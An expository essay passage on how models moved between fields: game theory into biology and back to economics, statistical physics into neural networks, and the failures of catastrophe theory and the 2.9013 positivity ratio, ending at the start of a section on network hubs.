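In some contests neither animal attacks, and the one that waits longer wins. Suppose winning adds v units of fitness and each animal loses one unit of fitness per unit of time it waits. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a mutant could do better by waiting slightly longer or by giving up at once. In the stable mix of waiting times, the expected gain from waiting another moment equals the loss, so the opponent's chance of quitting per unit of time must always be 1/v. Waiting times therefore follow an exponential distribution.

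After the 1973 paper, Maynard Smith learned that Geoff Parker had already observed mixed strategies in dung flies. Males wait at fresh cow droppings for females, and fewer females arrive as the dung ages. A male's best time to leave depends on how many rivals stay. Parker found that males left at widely varying times and that early and late leavers mated at about the same rate, as the theory predicts for a stable mix of strategies.

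The males also fight over females. Grodwohl and Parker report that the lengths of these fights looked roughly consistent with the waiting game, but that further work showed the male already holding the female had the advantage. The model assumes equal contestants, so this was another case in which it fit reasonably well despite a false assumption.

Payoffs are harder to observe than waiting times. Richard Dawkins wrote in 1976 that biologists knew too little to give realistic numbers, but by 1989 he was citing measurements on golden digger wasps. A female normally digs a burrow and stocks it with food for her young, but sometimes two females stock the same burrow and only one of them lays an egg in it. Jane Brockmann had recorded this behaviour in detail, and analysed it with Dawkins and Alan Grafen. They first treated founding a burrow and joining one as two strategies, which should earn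 equal payoffs if both persist, but founders did about twice as well.

They then assumed that a wasp entering a burrow cannot tell whether another wasp is using it, so any sharing is accidental. This second model fitted the wasps in New Hampshire but not those in Michigan. Brockmann had expected to find an early form of social life, but the measured payoffs counted against it.

### What genetics changes

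An ESS analysis usually leaves out genetics. It assumes that a population can come to consist of animals that play the best strategy, which is not always true.

Hamilton checked the sex ratio formula with a computer simulation of wasps, whose sons develop from unfertilised eggs. For two mothers, the unbeatable share of sons was between 20.5% and 21.5%, not the 25% given by the formula, and Hamilton could not explain the difference. Taylor and Bulmer later derived the correct ratio for such species in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio* (1980). For two mothers, it is 3/14, or 21.4%. In another run, Hamilton set three genotypes to produce 40%, 25% and 10% sons. The population settled at 17.5% sons because the 25% type carried two different versions of the gene and could not breed true.

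So the simple analysis got the direction right but the number wrong by a few percentage points. Genetics can also make a bigger difference. Peter Hammerstein and Susan Riechert spent years measuring payoffs in a desert spider that fights over sites for its web. Spiders in dry grassland behaved much as the theory predicted, but those beside a river did not. Hammerstein and Riechert suggested that spiders from elsewhere keep bringing in genes that do not suit the riverside. Brockmann and colleagues offered the same explanation for the Michigan wasps. Almost any failed prediction could be explained this way, so the explanation needs independent evidence. Later work on the spiders provided it by showing that the two populations differ genetically and that many genes do flow into the riverside one, but the explanation remained a guess for the wasps.

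### Populations that never settle

A population might also never reach an equilibrium. John Haigh, a mathematician who worked with Maynard Smith, showed in 1974 that a game with two pure strategies always has an ESS but that a game with three may have none. A simulated population playing such a game cycled. Maynard Smith added that every game they had so far thought of as a model of a biological process had an ESS.

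Biologists later found cycles in side-blotched lizards, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* explains that orange males take large territories from blue males but cannot watch all the females in them. Yellow males resemble females and sneak in to mate. Blue males keep yellow males out by guarding their females closely. Each type can therefore spread when the type it beats is common. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* confirmed this pattern with records of one population from 1990 to 2013 and three experimental populations. Researchers looked for similar behaviour in the colour types of the common wall lizard and did not find it, so the colours alone are not evidence of such a game.

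Bacteria allow a more controlled test. Some *E. coli* produce colicin, a poison that kills sensitive strains. Making the poison slows growth, so resistant bacteria that don't make it outgrow the producers. Resistance also slows growth, so sensitive bacteria outgrow the resistant ones. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew all three together. On an undisturbed plate, where cells compete only with their neighbours, all three survived. In a shaken flask, the producers wiped out the sensitive strain, and then the resistant strain took over. The replicator equation assumes that any individual can meet any other, as in the flask, but in a real population a strain that reaches zero does not come back.

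The original claim about fighting has held up less well than the method. Price wanted to show that selection usually leads to peaceful settlements, but Grodwohl and Parker point out that many animals do themselves great harm by fighting. By then, however, biologists were using the ESS for many other problems, including parental care, signalling, mating types and the sex ratio (Leimar and McNamara 2023, *Game theory in biology*).

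### The return to economics

The political scientist Robert Axelrod brought the biologists' version of game theory back to the social sciences in 1980. He had run a computer tournament of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Axelrod asked whether the winner, tit for tat, was an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) to see if it could last.

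By the late 1980s, economists had worked out that reaching a Nash equilibrium required more knowledge and reasoning than anyone could expect of real people. Insects evidently managed without reasoning, which gave economists a reason to be interested in evolutionary game theory. Immanuel Bomze had proved in 1986 that an evolutionarily stable strategy is always a Nash equilibrium when everyone plays it. Grüne-Yanoff finds that many economists took such proofs as justification for keeping their equilibrium and changing only their explanation of how people reach it. This fits Herfeld's observation that economists are more open to borrowed models that leave their idea of equilibrium intact.

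Others hoped the ESS would select one equilibrium in games that have many, but it often failed to because many games of interest to economists have no ESS. In 1997 the economist Larry Samuelson warned that "we must do more than simply borrow techniques from biologists."

The mapping between biology and economics was also weak. A lizard's strategy spreads through its offspring, but people copy, learn and change their minds. Grüne-Yanoff (2013) argues that biologists and economists idealise too differently in using the replicator equation for it to describe a common mechanism. Economists often spoke of social selection, or of "memes", pieces of culture that supposedly reproduce themselves, without finding out what was being copied or how. Robert Sugden was an exception. His 1986 book on property and other conventions replaced fitness with people's own expectations and reproduction with learning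 from experience. Most work stayed closer to biology and further from data. *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a 2018 survey, still listed testing theories of how preferences evolve as future work.

### The five questions

Biologists took very little from game theory, mainly the payoff table. Grüne-Yanoff notes that the more a biologist knew about game theory, the less influence they had on its use in biology. Fisher had solved a game with mixed strategies in 1934 and suggested in 1958 that species might play such strategies, and Lewontin had studied the game theory textbooks closely. Maynard Smith, who had more influence than either, got several points of the original theory wrong and later insisted that he had taken only the mathematics.

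In the new mapping, a strategy is an inherited way of behaving and a payoff is its effect on reproduction. Biologists can record numbers of sons, waiting times and throat colours fairly easily, but measuring payoffs can take years of fieldwork. The assumptions used to construct the theory never hold exactly. Hamilton's simulation and the work on spiders show how researchers found out which departures from those assumptions matter.

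By definition, rare mutants cannot invade an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), and a biologist who adjusts the payoffs after watching the animals can make almost any behaviour stable in the model. Biologists got falsifiable predictions by setting the payoffs beforehand, as Hamilton did by counting grandchildren, or by measuring them, as Brockmann's team did.

Biologists began changing most of game theory as soon as they adopted it, because the original theory obviously did not describe animals such as wasps. They replaced the players' reasoning with inherited strategies and maximin with the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), and then added an equation for change over time. When economists later adopted the biologists' version, it already looked like their own theory, and Grüne-Yanoff estimates that they took about ten years to see that it needed rebuilding.

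## Case history: statistical physics in neural networks

Statistical physics derives the large-scale behaviour of matter from the interactions of its particles. Biologists needed two attempts to make good use of information theory and two for game theory, but physicists had precise results about neural networks within three years of John Hopfield's 1982 paper. Most of these results describe networks that few engineers use, and engineers adopted other methods from physics less directly.

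### From magnets to spin glasses

The Ising model, named after the physicist Ernst Ising, represents a magnet as a set of atoms whose spins sᵢ point either up (+1) or down (−1). Each pair of atoms has a coupling Jᵢⱼ, and the energy of an arrangement, summed over all pairs, is

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

A positive coupling lowers the energy when two spins agree, and a negative coupling lowers it when they differ. Heat disturbs the spins, so at temperature T (in suitable units) an arrangement with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). Two spins with a coupling of 1 agree 88% of the time at T = 1 but 55% at T = 10.

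With many spins, the number of arrangements matters too. There is one way for every spin to point up, but a vast number of ways for half of them to. The thermodynamic entropy S is the logarithm of the number of arrangements that share the same large-scale properties. (If they are all equally likely, Shannon's formula gives the same quantity, apart from units.) The total probability of a large-scale state is therefore proportional to e^S × e^(−E/T), or e^(−F/T), where

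F = E − TS

is the free energy. A large system spends almost all its time where F is lowest. At low temperatures the energy term dominates and the spins line up, while at high temperatures the entropy term dominates and they point at random.

Caprioti, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning About Learning*, work out where one behaviour gives way to the other in a magnet whose spins all have equal couplings. If J is the combined strength of one spin's couplings, the average spin m satisfies

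m = tanh(Jm/T)

Above T = J, the only solution is m = 0. Below it, the magnet acquires a direction, and m is 0.53 at T = 0.9J and 0.96 at T = 0.5J. A change in collective behaviour at a sharp threshold is called a phase transition.

In a spin glass, the couplings between atoms are a random mixture of positive and negative. Suppose the coupling is positive between atoms A and B and between B and C, but negative between A and C. No arrangement satisfies all three couplings, and six of the eight possible arrangements tie for the lowest energy. A large spin glass has a huge number of stable states. According to Caprioti and colleagues, physicists wanted to know how many there were, but not which ones.

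### Memories as energy minima

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, worked in the other direction, choosing the states first and then finding couplings that make them stable. The aim was a memory that retrieves a whole item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from "& Wannier, (1941)". The mapping has four parts:

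- A spin becomes a neuron, which is either firing (+1) or silent (−1). Hopfield wrote 0 for silent, but most later papers use −1.
- A coupling Jᵢⱼ becomes the strength of the synapse, the connection between neurons i and j.
- The neurons update one at a time in random order. Neuron i adds up its inputs, hᵢ = Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ, and fires if the total is positive.
- A memory becomes a pattern of firing at a minimum of the energy.

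To store a set of patterns in N neurons, the rule is

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ

where ξᵢ is the state of neuron i in a pattern and the sum runs over the patterns. Neurons that usually agree get a positive connection, much as the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed for real brains in 1949.

Eight neurons are enough to show recall with two memories:

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
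| Memory A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Memory B | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Damaged copy of A | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

Without the factor 1/N, the connection between two neurons is 2 if they agree in both memories, −2 if they differ in both, and 0 otherwise. Neuron 1 has a connection of 2 to neuron 3 and of −2 to neurons 6 and 8. In the damaged copy its total input is 2(1) − 2(−1) − 2(−1) = 6, so it starts to fire. The other seven neurons already match the signs of their inputs, so the network has recovered memory A. The energy has fallen from −12 to −24.

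The energy falls whenever a neuron changes state. A change of Δsᵢ in one neuron changes the energy by −hᵢΔsᵢ, which is negative because the neuron moves towards the sign of hᵢ. A network with finitely many states must therefore come to rest. The proof requires symmetric connections (Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ).

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described on-off neurons in 1943. Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, notes that William Little proposed a memory model similar to Hopfield's eight years before Hopfield did. Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, attributes Hopfield's progress to the restriction to symmetric connections. Without that restriction, the model has no energy function and is intractable.

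### How much a network can hold

Stored patterns interfere with one another. When a network of N neurons is in one of P random stored patterns, each neuron's input is its correct value, +1 or −1, plus noise from the other patterns with a variance of about P/N. A neuron flips if the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.5% of the time when P = 0.15N. In Hopfield's simulations of 100 neurons, five memories were almost always stable. With 15, about half ended up with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into something quite different.

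This estimate covers only one round of updates, and each wrong neuron can cause more errors. Physicists already had a tool for this kind of feedback, the replica method, which averages over random couplings by taking n copies of a system and letting n shrink to zero. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used it to calculate the free energy of a very large Hopfield network. Up to about 0.138 patterns per neuron, every memory has a stable state close to it, with at most 1.5% of the neurons wrong. Above that ratio, all these states disappear at once.

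The calculation also reconciled its limit with a lower one that other researchers had proved. They had shown that the stored patterns themselves are stable only below N/(2 ln N), or about 540 patterns for 10,000 neurons rather than 1,380. The lower limit applies when every neuron must be correct. But the replica calculation was not a proof. It gave a slightly negative entropy at zero temperature, which is impossible for the logarithm of a count, and Amit and colleagues warned that the true limit might be slightly above 0.138.

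In 1987 and 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns a network could store under the best possible storage rule. This required a new mapping, which *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) also uses. The weights now vary as spins do, the patterns stay fixed like the random couplings in a spin glass, and the energy is the number of errors. Gardner calculated what share of all possible weight settings stores a given number of random patterns, and how many patterns reduce this share to zero. For a neuron with N weights, the limit is 2N patterns.

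That number was not new. The engineer Thomas Cover had obtained it in 1965 by counting the ways a flat surface can divide a set of points. Gardner's method, however, could handle further conditions. Suppose that each pattern's input must clear the threshold by a margin κ, measured in units of the input's typical size, so that small disturbances do no harm. The capacity per weight is then

α = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

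where φ is the bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of κ. A margin of zero gives 2, and a margin of one gives 0.52.

### Networks that learn

In a Hopfield network somebody has to supply the patterns. In 1985 David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski introduced the Boltzmann machine, which learns the probabilities of patterns in data. Its neurons fire at random, at rates that make each state's probability proportional to e^(−E/T). Some neurons are visible and hold the data, while others are hidden and can represent more complicated regularities. The learning rule is

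ΔJᵢⱼ ∝ pᵢⱼ(data) − pᵢⱼ(free)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that neurons i and j fire together, either with the visible neurons fixed to the data or with the whole network running freely. Learning stops when the two agree.

Training was slow because the network had to settle before each measurement. A "restricted" version, with no connections among the visible neurons or among the hidden ones, was faster. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues used stacks of these restricted machines to prepare deep networks for ordinary training. Bialek considers this work crucial in convincing researchers that very deep networks could learn. Engineers have since moved to other methods. In his Nobel lecture, Hinton called the machines "historical enzymes" because they helped bring about the shift to deep learning and were then no longer needed.

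Physicists also extended Gardner's approach to predict how well a network does on new examples. Typically, a "teacher" network labels random inputs and a "student" of the same design learns from the labels. If each of the N weights can only be +1 or −1, the error of a typical student that fits all the examples drops suddenly to zero at about 1.25N examples. Below that number, many wrong settings also fit. Above it, only the teacher's own setting remains. (Singular learning theory describes a related trade-off between fit and the volume of good settings in networks with continuous weights.)

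### Two theories of learning

In *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), Carleo, Cirac and colleagues date the peak of this work to the early 1990s and judge that it had "rather minor influence" on machine learning. Machine learning researchers relied on worst-case bounds. One common bound uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that a model can label in every possible way. If this dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, the error on new examples will be close to the training error, whatever distribution the examples come from.

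The physicists' curves were more exact, but they assumed random inputs and a known teacher, and at the time most lacked rigorous proofs. An engineer with a collection of photographs could not tell whether the curves applied to it. Interest in neural networks as a whole also declined. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (Dawid, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) places a second "AI winter" in the mid-1990s.

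The worst-case bounds then proved weak for deep networks. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks that classify images well can also learn random labels. The bounds give no useful guarantee for a model this flexible, yet the same networks do well on new images after training on the true labels. Physicists had a better starting point. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes* credits them with first identifying "double descent", in work on single-layer networks. As a model grows, its error on new data rises near the point where it can just fit every training example, then falls again.

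This early result did not lead engineers to build large networks, though. Carleo and colleagues attribute the successes after 2010 to larger networks, better data and a training algorithm from the 1980s. They describe a more practical outcome in network analysis, where physicists calculated in 2011 when communities, such as groups of friends, can be found in a sparse network. The 2011 work inspired new algorithms for sparse data, and mathematicians have since proved many of the related formulas.

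### Physics in modern deep learning

An untrained deep network has random weights, and a signal must pass through all its layers. Suppose each neuron has n inputs with weights of variance v/n, and outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each layer then multiplies the signal's average square by v/2. If v = 1, fifty layers shrink the average square by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, while v = 2 keeps it steady. Kaiming He and colleagues derived the rule v = 2 in 2015 without using physics, and it became a standard way to set initial weights.

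In 2016 and 2017 Ben Poole, Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues followed two inputs through a random network using mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces a neuron's many individual inputs with their overall statistics. With some settings, different inputs become indistinguishable after enough layers, while with others, tiny differences grow chaotically. Information travels through many layers only near the boundary between these behaviors, and Schoenholz and colleagues found that how far it travels predicts how deep a network can be and still train. In 2018 another team used the theory to train a plain image network with 10,000 layers. Most practitioners avoid the problem by adding shortcuts between layers and rescaling the signals.

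A related theory helps developers choose the learning rate, the size of each training step. The best rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. In a neuron with n inputs, the random initial weights partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only as √n. The changes made during training tend to push in the same direction, so their combined effect grows as n. With Adam, a common training algorithm that makes all changes roughly equal in size, the learning rate for the middle layers should therefore shrink as 1/n. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues derived rules for every layer by studying infinitely wide networks, much as physicists study systems of infinitely many particles. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million weights, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training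 the large model. The proofs rest on probability theory, so the work borrows from physics mainly the idea of taking such a limit.

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, owe more. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues adapted them from non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that are still changing, such as ink spreading through water. Their method adds noise to an image in many small steps:

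xₜ = √(1 − β) xₜ₋₁ + √β ε

Here ε is random noise drawn anew at each step, and the two coefficients keep the total variance at 1. With β = 0.02, about 0.6% of the original image's amplitude remains after 500 steps. A network learns to reverse one step at a time. This is feasible because the reverse of a very small step also has bell-shaped noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and runs the steps in reverse. In 2020 Jonathan Ho and colleagues simplified the training and produced images good enough to attract wide interest. Pei compares the process to the Langevin equation, which describes a particle jostled by heat.

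| Result | Present use |
|---|---|
| Diffusion models | Widespread, especially for images |
| Rules for carrying settings to larger models | Used in training some large models |
| Theory of signals in deep networks | Guides some designs; the standard initial weights do not depend on it |
| Restricted Boltzmann machines | Important around 2006, now rare in deep learning |
| Hopfield's storage limit, Gardner's capacity, sudden transitions in student networks | Mostly descriptions of idealised networks |

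### Symmetric synapses and a Nobel Prize

Real synapses are not symmetric, since one neuron can connect to another that does not connect back. Hopfield knew this and simulated a network with one-way connections. It made more errors but still had stable states, as expected from a calculation that the signal-to-noise ratio should fall by a factor of √2. In *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (1984), he replaced on-off neurons with ones whose output varies smoothly and found similar behaviour. So the model tolerates some biological detail, though this does not prove that brains store memories this way. Better evidence comes from the fly, where Bialek describes neurons that are physically arranged in a ring and seem to behave as an extension of the model predicts.

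The objection matters less to engineers, because an artificial network does not have to resemble a brain. But most networks that engineers build are not symmetric either, because signals run from input to output, and they have no Hopfield energy function.

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Hopfield and Hinton for work that enabled machine learning with neural networks. Some physicists objected on social media that this was not real physics. Bialek, who describes Hopfield as a mentor and friend, replies that the boundaries of physics have always moved, and that many physicists once looked down on the study of solids too. The prize also implies a causal claim about how machine learning developed. Even Bialek is cautious about that claim, allowing that ChatGPT might have appeared without the Hopfield model or the Boltzmann machine, although the actual path went through both.

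In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square in the energy function with steeper functions, which raises the number of memories the network can store from a fraction of N to as much as an exponential in N. Researchers later connected these networks to attention, the mechanism by which language models select relevant earlier words. But engineers had developed attention separately, so the physics is an interpretation of a design that already worked.

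Recent assessments differ by field. Caprioti and colleagues still treat the Hopfield network as the basic model of how brains encode memories. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, review its spread to problems such as how cells specialise and how molecules self-assemble. Pei, writing about artificial networks, is less positive and concedes that researchers can connect spin glasses only with simplified networks, not with those in wide use.

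### The five questions

Researchers carried over far more than biologists took from game theory: an energy function, the free energy, and methods for averaging over disorder.

However, the spins represented neurons in Hopfield's model and weights in Gardner's. Pei's table of equivalents pairs spins with neurons but energy with the training loss, which training lowers by changing weights. Anyone who uses the table must therefore specify which mapping applies. Developers can read every weight and every neuron's output directly, but temperature is harder to identify. In a Boltzmann machine somebody sets it, but ordinary training has only the randomness from picking batches of examples, which Carleo and colleagues say resembles thermal noise in some ways and not in others.

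The storage limit was derived for very large networks with symmetric connections and unrelated patterns. The last condition is easy to violate. When Hopfield stored two patterns that differed in only 10 of 100 neurons, they often merged into one. Designers of diffusion models can avoid violating their theory's assumptions about the noise because they add it themselves and can make it follow the equation exactly.

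A theorem guarantees that the energy of a symmetric network always falls, so no simulation could refute that claim. Researchers tested the storage limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron and the predicted depth of trainable networks by running the networks, and either prediction could have failed.

The largest changes came from people who wanted networks to learn. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski added hidden neurons but kept the symmetric connections. Engineers who trained layered networks dropped the symmetry and so lost the energy function that had attracted physicists.

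## Case histories of transfers that failed or faded

The three transfers described so far all produced lasting results, two of them only at the second attempt. That makes them poor evidence about what success depends on. In each, for example, researchers could eventually measure what most of the symbols stood for, but that doesn't explain their success if researchers whose transfers failed could do the same. Checking this requires looking at failures, which are harder to study because most borrowed ideas disappear without anyone writing down why. Catastrophe theory, the "positivity ratio" and scale-free networks are exceptions, because critics published detailed criticisms of each and defenders answered.

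### Catastrophe theory

In the 1960s the French mathematician René Thom set out to classify the ways a gradual change in conditions can cause a sudden change of state. His theory deals with systems that settle where some quantity V, such as energy, is lower than in all neighbouring states. V also depends on outside conditions, called control factors. As these change, the valley where the system rests can flatten and vanish, and the system then drops into another.

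Thom found that this comes in only seven varieties with up to four control factors, leaving aside special cases that the slightest change in V would remove. With two control factors, the only varieties are the fold and the cusp. *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market* (Robbin, 2013) explains that two systems count as the same variety if smoothly stretching and bending the axes turns one into the other. The theorem therefore determines the general shape of what happens near a jump, but not any numerical values.

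In the cusp, with state x and control factors a and b,

V = x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx

The system can rest only where V is level, which means where

x³ + ax + b = 0

This equation has three solutions if 4a³ + 27b² is negative and one if it is positive. With a = −3, it has three when b is between −2 and 2. The outer two are valleys, and the middle one is the ridge between them.

| b | Upper valley | Lower valley |
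|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2.10 | none |
| −2 | 2 | −1 (appears) |
| 0 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| 2 | 1 (vanishes) | −2 |
| 3 | none | −2.10 |

Suppose the system starts in the upper valley and b slowly rises. The state slides from 2.10 to 1, then falls to −2 when b reaches 2. If b then decreases, the state stays in the lower valley until b reaches −2, where it jumps from −1 to 2. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. If a is positive, there is only one valley whatever the value of b, and x changes smoothly.

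### Angry dogs and prison riots

The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman gave the theory its name and many of its applications. His 1976 *Scientific American* article, *Catastrophe Theory*, begins with the example of a dog. Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, had proposed that a dog's open mouth shows its rage and its flattened ears show its fear. Zeeman made rage and fear the control factors and let x represent the dog's behaviour, from retreat through cowering and growling to attack. A dog that is both enraged and afraid may attack or flee but is unlikely to do anything in between. An attacking dog that grows steadily more frightened should therefore keep attacking for a while and then suddenly run.

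Zeeman used the same folded surface to model quarrels, self-pity, declarations of war and stock-market crashes, and a more elaborate one to model anorexia. He expected the theory's most important uses to be in biology and the social sciences, and wrote that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, a catastrophe must describe it. He was more modest about the dog model, conceding that it did not yet explain the behaviour, and looked forward to experimental tests in the coming decade.

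Nobody could write down the function V for the dog model. Zeeman suggested that V was the likelihood of each behaviour with its sign reversed, so that the dog settles at a peak of likelihood, and that networks in the brain hold it there. This was a guess, and even Hopfield's later energy function for neural networks requires symmetric connections. Because Thom's theorem allows any smooth bending of the axes, Zeeman could not use it to work out how a and b depend on the dog's ears and teeth, or how frightened the dog must be before it turns. The model's only remaining claim is that the dog turns suddenly, which Zeeman had assumed from the start.

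A model of reef fish did better because it made a prediction that could have proved false. It predicted that a fish guarding its nest would chase an intruder out to some distance from the nest before giving up, but that a fish returning to its nest would turn to fight an intruder only at a smaller distance. However, any system with hysteresis, including a thermostat, would show the same pattern, so confirming the prediction would provide little support for Thom's theorem in particular.

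Zeeman and colleagues applied catastrophe theory to data on riots at Gartree, an English prison, in 1972. According to Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, they used two control factors: "tension", measured by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits, and "alienation", measured by adding up punishments and segregation. They then read two cusp surfaces into the scatter of points. The theory doesn't imply that a sick prisoner and a welfare visit contribute equally to tension, or that either contributes at all, and other choices of measure would have moved the points. Rosser defends the use of catastrophe theory in economics but considers most of the criticism of this study valid.

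### The attack of 1977 and the replies

In a 1977 critique in *Nature*, Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann objected that most of the models were only qualitative, that the numbers in the others, such as the prison study, were spurious, and that the mathematical conditions rarely held. A system that always moves downhill on V can never return to an earlier state, so predator and prey populations that cycle have no such V. Many applications treated time as a control factor, which the theory does not allow. Thom's seven varieties are also a small part of the ways a system can change abruptly. Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, examined Isnard and Zeeman's model of war and concluded that its catastrophes merely restated that discontinuities exist.

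The defenders responded quickly. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, notes that letters to *Nature* pointed out many errors and misquotations in the critique, and that Zahler's answer contained some new ones. One of the letters, *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977), was by the physicist Michael Berry, who had used Thom's classification to predict new results about light and fluid flow and had confirmed them by experiment.

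The critics overreached in places. They argued that local data can never confirm a model's overall shape, because one can fit some surface to any set of points. Rosser replies that this argument would rule out every nonlinear model in statistics. The critics also called Zeeman's stock-market model unscientific because some of its traders follow trends, while economists at the time assumed that traders have rational expectations. In October 1987 the US market fell 22% in one day, and models with trend-followers have since become common.

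Thom, however, came to agree with much of the critique. He wrote in 1983 that the complaint about the models' practical inadequacy was "in essence well founded". He saw the theory as a way of understanding and classifying that had never needed numbers. A later defence, *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, also grants that the practical results are limited and asks readers to judge the theory by its philosophical implications.

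### What survived of it

Nobody had found a fault in Thom's theorem, and mathematicians still use it in singularity theory and bifurcation theory. Some of it predates Thom's work, since Hassler Whitney had described the fold and the cusp by 1955.

In physics the theory works where known laws supply V. If you squeeze a strip of cardboard from both ends until it bows upwards and then press on the middle, it snaps down. Squeezing changes a, pressing changes b, and V includes the elastic energy of the strip. The bright curve with a sharp point that sunlight makes in a cup of coffee is another cusp, since light takes paths whose travel time is level with respect to small changes, and travel time serves as V. The magnet from statistical physics also reduces to the cusp equation near its threshold. For average spin m in an outside field h,

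m³ + 3(1 − J/T)m − 3h/T = 0

Even in physics, the cusp gives the wrong growth rate near a liquid's critical point. It implies that just below the critical temperature, the density difference between liquid and vapour grows as the square root of the distance from that temperature. The measured difference grows roughly as the cube root, because fluctuations of every size matter there and the potential V is no longer smooth.

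Biologists kept at least one idea from catastrophe theory. In 1976 Jonathan Cooke and Zeeman proposed that each cell in part of an early embryo has an internal clock, and that at each tick a wave of sudden change moving from head to tail turns one block of cells into a future segment of the spine. In 1997 biologists found a gene in chick embryos that switches on and off every 90 minutes, the time one segment takes to form. Biologists still use this "clock and wavefront" model, though the clock did not come from Thom's work.

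The mathematics of catastrophe theory is correct for any system that has a potential function V. Zeeman's mistake was to apply it to dogs and prisons without evidence that they have one. In the psychological and social models, nobody could say what V was or how to measure the control parameters a and b, and little could have proved the models false.

### The 2.9013 ratio

Catastrophe theory could be applied without giving numbers, but Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada gave an exact threshold in *Positive Affect and the Complex Dynamics of Human Flourishing* (2005). They claimed that people flourish if they have at least 2.9013 positive emotions for every negative one, and languish below that ratio.

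The number comes from equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used in 1963 to describe a layer of fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)
dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − bZ

Here X is the speed at which the fluid turns over, and Y and Z describe how its temperature varies from place to place. The strength of the heating is r. When r is above 1, the fluid can turn over steadily, with Z = r − 1. This steady flow becomes unstable at

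r = σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1)

The parameter σ compares how fast the fluid spreads momentum and heat, and b depends on the shape of the rolling currents. Lorenz set σ to 10 and b to 8/3, which makes the threshold 24.74.

Losada had earlier recorded the meetings of 60 business teams and counted approving and disapproving remarks, questions and assertions, and references to the team and to outsiders. In the new mapping, X became the balance between asking and asserting, Y the balance between attention to others and to oneself, and Z "emotional space". The heating r became "connectivity", a count of how strongly the members influenced one another. Losada then converted Z into a ratio of positive to negative remarks by subtracting 16, the value at which the simulation happened to start, and dividing by b. At the threshold this gives

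(24.7368 − 1 − 16) / (8/3) = 2.9013

Every number in this calculation comes from the fluid or the simulation rather than from anybody's emotions. If σ is 7, which is about right for water at room temperature, the same steps give a ratio of 3.6. Starting the simulation at 15 instead of 16 gives 3.28. With Lorenz's constants, chaotic motion can already persist from about r = 24.06, below the threshold used here, and that value would make the ratio 2.65.

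Fredrickson and Losada also collected data, asking 188 students to report their emotions every day for four weeks. Students who counted as flourishing on a questionnaire had an average ratio of positive to negative emotions of 3.2 in one group and 3.4 in another, while the rest averaged 2.3 and 2.1. These averages are on the expected sides of the proposed threshold of 2.9, but they would also be on the expected sides of 2.5 or 3.1. They are equally compatible with a gradual relationship that has no threshold.

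Nick Brown, then a part-time master's student in psychology, noticed the problem and wrote the refutation, *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* (2013), with the physicist Alan Sokal and the psychologist Harris Friedman. They found no theoretical or empirical justification for applying the Lorenz equations to emotions. Such equations require quantities that vary smoothly and whose present values determine how they change next, and Losada had not shown that remarks in a meeting behave like that.

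*American Psychologist* withdrew the mathematical modelling and the predictions based on it, but not the whole article. The withdrawn predictions included the ratio of 2.9 and an upper limit of 11.6, above which positivity was supposed to do harm. Fredrickson accepted that there was reason to question the mathematics but defended the more general claim that, within limits, people with higher ratios do better. Brown and colleagues replied that the data gave no good evidence for a tipping point of any size. Psychologists did not need the Lorenz equations to study the claim that flourishing people report relatively more positive emotions.

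The mapping was at fault again, and it was worse than in the dog model. Zeeman at least chose variables that plausibly affect whether a dog attacks. Losada named his symbols and measured some of them, but none of the assumptions used to derive the fluid equations had a counterpart in a meeting. Being able to count something also does not justify a mapping, because one can count approving remarks and still have no reason to treat the count as the variable Z.

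### Hubs everywhere

Network researchers had neither problem. Their symbols stood for the nodes of a network and the links between them, which anyone with the data can count. If the links in a large network are placed at random, the number of links per node follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of four links per node, about one node in 100 million would have 20 or more. Many real networks have far more hubs, or highly connected nodes, than that.

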